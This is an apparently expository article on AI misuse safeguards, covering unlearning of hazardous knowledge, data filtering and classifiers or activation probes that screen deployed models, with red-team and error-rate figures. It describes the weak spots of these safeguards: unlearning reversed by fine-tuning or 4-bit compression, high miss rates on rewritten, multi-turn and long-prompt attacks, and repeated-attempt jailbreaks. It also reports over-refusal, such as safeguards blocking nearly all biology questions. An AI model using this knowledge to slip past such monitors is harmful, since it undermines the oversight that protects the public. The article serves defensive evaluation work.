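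The comparison overstates the advantage of filtering, because a real filter would miss some harmful texts and discard some harmless ones. RMU may also improve with scale. In the Qwen-2.5 family its score rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion, but Kale and Harris didn't train a version of the largest model on only harmless texts for comparison. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out subjects such as bioterrorism. The models had also learned the harmful material through fine-tuning shortly before unlearning it, and knowledge from pretraining may respond differently.

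Some researchers try to prevent the damage mathematically. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations on harmless questions and found the few directions that account for 95% of their variation. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the method multiplies every weight update $\Delta W$ by $P = I - VV^{\top}$. For any activation $h$ that lies entirely along the protected directions, $Ph = 0$, so the update changes nothing:

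$$(\Delta W P)\,h = \Delta W (P h) = 0$$

The guarantee covers only directions used in the sample of harmless questions. On one model, Granite-4.2-3B, the method lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 38% to 28%, close to guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on the general exam MMLU from 52% to 32%. The model still answered 99.8% of the harmless test questions, but that score counts any answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't reflect the drop in accuracy.

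On Qwen3.5-4B, the same method preserved general accuracy but removed little of the hazardous knowledge. The model complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, but its WMDP accuracy fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti acknowledges that the model had mainly learned to refuse. Ronchetti also reports that 100 steps of fine-tuning failed to restore the lost accuracy, but this is weak evidence of tamper resistance because the model had lost only about one percentage point. In every configuration where WMDP accuracy fell substantially, general accuracy fell too.

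### Loss of unlearning under compression

An unlearned model can regain knowledge without further training. People who run open models often compress them to fit on cheaper hardware, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, the most that 4 bits can represent. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, argue that this rounding undoes unlearning because most methods change billions of weights by tiny amounts. In their experiments, the average change was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between levels.

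The tests covered six unlearning methods on two models with about 8 billion parameters. Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression then raised it to 31.0%. If rounding the weights had erased all the changes made by unlearning, accuracy would have returned to about 76%, so that explanation is incomplete. Presumably, some weights are so close to the boundary between two rounding levels that even a tiny change makes them round to the other level, and across billions of weights this preserves much of the effect.

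Compression undid more of the unlearning in some cases. SimNPO, which penalises the model for giving high probability to unwanted answers, lowered Qwen-3-8B's score on the cybersecurity questions from 53.7% to 27.0%, but compression raised it to 40.3%, reversing half of the drop. Most of the other changes were under four points, and some were decreases. Zhang and colleagues (2025), whom Sadhu and colleagues cite, had earlier reported recovery of up to 83%.

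Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that changes only about 3% of the weights, those most responsible for the unwanted answers, and makes each change large enough to span at least one gap between rounding levels. The method lowered Llama's biology accuracy to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%, while its MMLU score dropped by only three points. The unlearning survived compression, but 39% is still well above guessing, and Qwen scored 58% after compression. They tested six methods but not RMU or circuit breaking, so how well those two survive compression remains open. Compression should not undo filtering, since rounding can't restore knowledge that a model never acquired.

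A developer can check for this problem with little extra work by repeating the unlearning tests on a compressed copy before release. For an open model, the check should cover the common compression formats, because the developer doesn't control which one people use.

### When unlearning is the practical choice

Despite these weaknesses, unlearning is sometimes the only practical remedy. Kale and Harris note that a model can acquire hazardous knowledge when a third party fine-tunes it on data the original developer doesn't control. A company that adapts an open model can't filter the corpus its supplier used. Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, train image generators that confine unwanted concepts to a detachable branch of the network. They still regard unlearning as necessary for any concept the developer identifies only after pretraining.

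For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, a long unlearning run of 300 million tokens would take roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used for pretraining. A developer who finds a new hazard every few months could have enough compute to run unlearning each time but not to repeat pretraining.

The fragility of unlearning matters more when outsiders have the model's weights. The developer of a closed model controls the fine-tuning and compression that could reverse unlearning, so damage to harmless knowledge is the greater concern. Anyone can reverse unlearning in an open model by fine-tuning it on suitable text, so its developer has more reason to filter the training data. The developer can also add circuit breaking to protect against harmful information supplied in the prompt.

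Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one might combine the advantages of both approaches. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained from scratch this way could match one trained only on harmless data. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it should not acquire most of the knowledge that unlearning merely hid. The developer wouldn't need to find every hazardous document in the original corpus, but would have to pay for another training run. Lee and colleagues only tested models of up to 500 million parameters, and tested their resistance to at most 500 steps of fine-tuning, far fewer than the 10,000 that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood.

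## Screening the exchanges of a deployed model

A pretraining filter runs once on each document, and correcting its mistakes requires unlearning or another training run. A classifier that screens a deployed model runs on every exchange, and the developer can replace it at any time. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a new classifier in place about three weeks later. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

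That 99% is recall on a single known technique, and attackers will look for others. Recall also varies widely between existing kinds of request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared several classifiers on 105,000 prompts. Meta's Llama Guard detected 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreak attempts. A developer who tested it only on plainly harmful requests would badly overestimate its recall on jailbreak attempts.

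### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind began with a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a model without refusal training write example prompts and replies for each category. They added translations, paraphrases and simulated attacks, then fine-tuned two language models on these examples, much as Chen and colleagues later did for their pretraining filter. One model screened the user's prompt, and the other scored the reply after every token so that it could stop an answer partway through.

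Neither classifier judged the reply together with the prompt, although a list of quantities and temperatures may be harmless as the answer to one question and dangerous as the answer to another. In the successor system, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier that reads the prompt and reply together. This took 50% more compute, so they put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, which passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier's flags lead only to a second check, the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

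In the final version, a probe replaces the smaller classifier. If $h_t$ is the list of the model's activations at token $t$, taken from every layer, the probe's score is a weighted sum:

$$z_t = a \cdot h_t + b$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and the constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They average the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a flag.

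The probe has to score unfinished replies, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges start identically and only one becomes hazardous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in the training loss that grows with its averaged score $\bar z_t$:

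$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe incurs almost no penalty for giving a low score to the opening of a hazardous exchange, but it incurs a heavy penalty for a single high score in a harmless one. The heavy penalty is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop a reply.

The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with a text classifier's, weighted 55 to 45, and refuses fewer than one in 100 of them.

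Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that the classifiers caused on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also give figures for four systems measured in the same way:

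| System | Compute, relative to the first | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 28% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the first system and the last, and were even lower for the two systems in between. Compute fell much more. For the first three systems, the team had chosen thresholds that flag 0.1% of the ordinary public chats in WildChat. Refusals on real traffic were lower, at 0.04% to 0.07%, so WildChat gave a usable but somewhat high estimate.

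### Flag rate, false positive rate and precision

The flag rate is the share of all exchanges that a classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. It is almost equal to the false positive rate when hazards are very rare, because nearly all the exchanges are harmless. Since a classifier can't correctly flag more hazardous exchanges than exist, the flag rate and the prevalence $\pi$ together limit its precision:

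$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\pi}{\text{flag rate}}$$

Suppose a model handles 100 million exchanges, one in a million is hazardous, and the classifier flags 0.05% of the total. There are then 100 hazardous exchanges and 50,000 flags. Even if the classifier catches all 100, 499 of every 500 flags are false, which is a precision of 0.2%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only blocks the reply, about one in 2,000 harmless exchanges will fail, which most users will rarely notice. Having people review every flag, at five minutes each, would take about 4,200 hours and find at most 100 hazardous exchanges. Banning an account after one flag would be indefensible because almost everyone banned would be innocent.

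More false alarms are tolerable when the response to a flagged request is milder than a refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that users still got an answer. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it gives no recall for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier misses more harmful content than the old one.

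The flag rate also depends on who is using the model, so an average over all sessions doesn't show how the safeguards affect a biologist. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one testing company, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

What counts as a false alarm depends partly on what the developer chooses to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign ones. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems, because the same request could come from a criminal. Blocking an honest tester is correct under the policy but still stops harmless work. The classifiers also block many low-risk requests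 as a "safety margin", to reduce the chance that a dangerous one gets through. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and said that the model's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Vetting users can reduce false alarms without changing the classifier's threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. This removes many of the people most likely to trigger false alarms from the screened population.

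### Red-teaming as a measure of misses

An elusion test on real traffic would take too many labels. To show that the classifier in the example missed no more than ten of the 100 hazardous exchanges, reviewers would have to label about 30 million unflagged exchanges and find none hazardous. Instead, developers pay people to attack the system and count how often they succeed.

Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions and counted a serious failure when an attack got harmful answers to more than five of them. The first system in the table had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the last had one in 198,000. The last system's failure rate is nearly four times lower, but it is based on a single failure. If the two systems were equally robust, a difference at least this large in the last system's favor would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

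The rate isn't a miss rate either, because a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while developing one attack. Failures per query therefore depend on how people work as well as on how robust the system is. The team also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns, and questions differ greatly in difficulty. In the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, four reports had a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, and more than 30 had one to the easiest.

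The time it takes to find a failure is a useful second measure because it reflects the effort an attacker needs. The one serious failure in the final system took 30 hours to find, and in an estimated 1,736 hours testers found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on all eight questions). But failing to find a jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists. The paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic's paid testers found none for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

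A red-team result also applies only to the exact system the red team attacked. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on their prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical deployment. The version with the 0.38% increase in refusals was a different system, which they tested only with automated attacks. It refused more than 95% of those attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

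Grading errors can inflate the count of failures. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading rubric, so some of the apparent failures contained little that would help an attacker. Red-teaming can also reveal faults that testing the classifier alone would miss. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

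### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose request fails can try again. If the classifier catches each attempt with probability $r$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in $n$ attempts is:

$$1 - r^n$$

With 99% recall, this is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100.

Real attempts aren't independent. A classifier with fixed thresholds gives the same verdict on the same text, and it tends to give the same verdict on slightly reworded requests. In the extreme case, 99% recall could mean that the classifier always catches 99% of attackers and never catches the other 1%. Then 100 attempts by a randomly chosen attacker would have a 1% chance of producing a miss, instead of the 63% expected if attempts were independent. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

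In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an automated attacker learns in this way. They had a language model attack Gemini with 100 harmful requests, making 20 runs of up to ten turns for each request. The attacker learned after each turn whether it had succeeded, but it still succeeded less often than ten independent first attempts would have, a rate the team calculated from its first-turn success rate. Newer attackers may learn more. In November 2026, Reflection AI, the developer of the Beam model, reported that its automated red-teamer had succeeded on 84% of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each, compared with 54% for an older method that also revises its attempts.

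Monitoring whole accounts makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed, because the provider can act on the flags from failed ones. If the classifier has 99% recall and the provider suspends an account at its third flag, an attacker who sends only hazardous requests has about a 3% chance of getting one past the classifier before suspension ($1 - 0.99^3$). With 20 accounts the chance rises to 45%, so the benefit depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and how well the provider can link them.

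Such a rule also needs a time limit. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, if false flags were independent, an innocent user would have an 8% chance of collecting three over 2,000 exchanges, compared with one in 50,000 over 100 exchanges. But false flags aren't independent, since a virology student will trigger them repeatedly. Suppose two exchanges from one account are either both hazardous or both harmless, with a one-in-a-million chance that they are hazardous. If the classifier flags both, the probability that they are hazardous would be about 80% if errors were independent, but only about 4% if a harmless user who has received one false flag has a 5% chance of another. Even after repeated flags, someone should therefore check what the user was asking before closing the account.

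A provider has to store requests to connect them over time. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic began retaining all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

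A single missed exchange is also seldom enough to do great harm. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a series of steps that all need accurate advice. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration. A universal jailbreak would break the independence assumption by getting detailed answers at every step, so they made such jailbreaks the target of their red-teaming.

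### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Instead of fixing a tolerable refusal rate and accepting the resulting recall, they chose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each $e_i$ is the error rate on one kind of prompt. False positives have a weight of 50 on ordinary prompts and 2 on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Misses have a weight of 5.

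These weights favour ordinary users less than they seem to, because they apply to rates and attacks are rare. In a million prompts with one attack, an extra percentage point of false positives means 10,000 more false alarms, while ten extra percentage points of misses mean an average of 0.1 more missed attacks. The formula counts these two changes equally, so one missed attack in effect counts as much as 100,000 false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count as much as only 100 false alarms.

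The team originally gave misses a weight of 1 but abandoned that weight because too many attacks got through. The table shows the effect on the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Type of prompt | Error | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, ordinary | False positives | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Very long, ordinary | False positives | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Short, harmless security question | False positives | 6.7% | 2.0% |
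| Short attack | Misses | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Attack over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Attack rewritten by a language model | Misses | 42.5% | 69.6% |

With either weighting, the miss rate on rewritten attacks is about four to five times the rate on plain short ones. These rates come from test sets, and the paper gives no error rates for the probes that Google later deployed in Gemini.

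Long prompts were the hardest design problem. The team trained most of its probes on short text, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, since a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A probe that takes the highest score instead can wrongly flag harmless prompts, because a few of their hundreds of thousands of tokens will score high by chance. One such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

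Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system allows a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to the language model. This probe can flag a prompt by itself, unlike the one in Anthropic's cascade. Sending fewer than 10% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide. They acknowledge that none of their techniques does much to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

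### Error rates from late 2026

The newest published figures come from Reflection AI, whose probe for Beam also targets hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), the probe carries a running summary of the conversation from token to token, so its score reflects earlier messages. The team used a language model to split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to label each chunk separately. A probe trained on these labels can flag a harmful request and then let the model's refusal through.

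Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign traces, which are records of whole sessions with an AI agent. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, reading the same conversations as text, detected 72.7%. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced the monitored model's output speed by 0.6%.

The 5% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because Reflection AI chose difficult benign traces and a long session has many more chances for a false alarm than a single query. The labels may also make the task look easier than it is. The team left a chunk unlabelled when the labelling model's answers to a set of policy questions conflicted, so the 93.1% excludes the most debatable cases.

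Alfano and colleagues also replayed outside red-teamers' attacks on Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, so the probe flagged about 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A replay can't show how the red-teamers would have changed their attacks if the probe had been blocking them.
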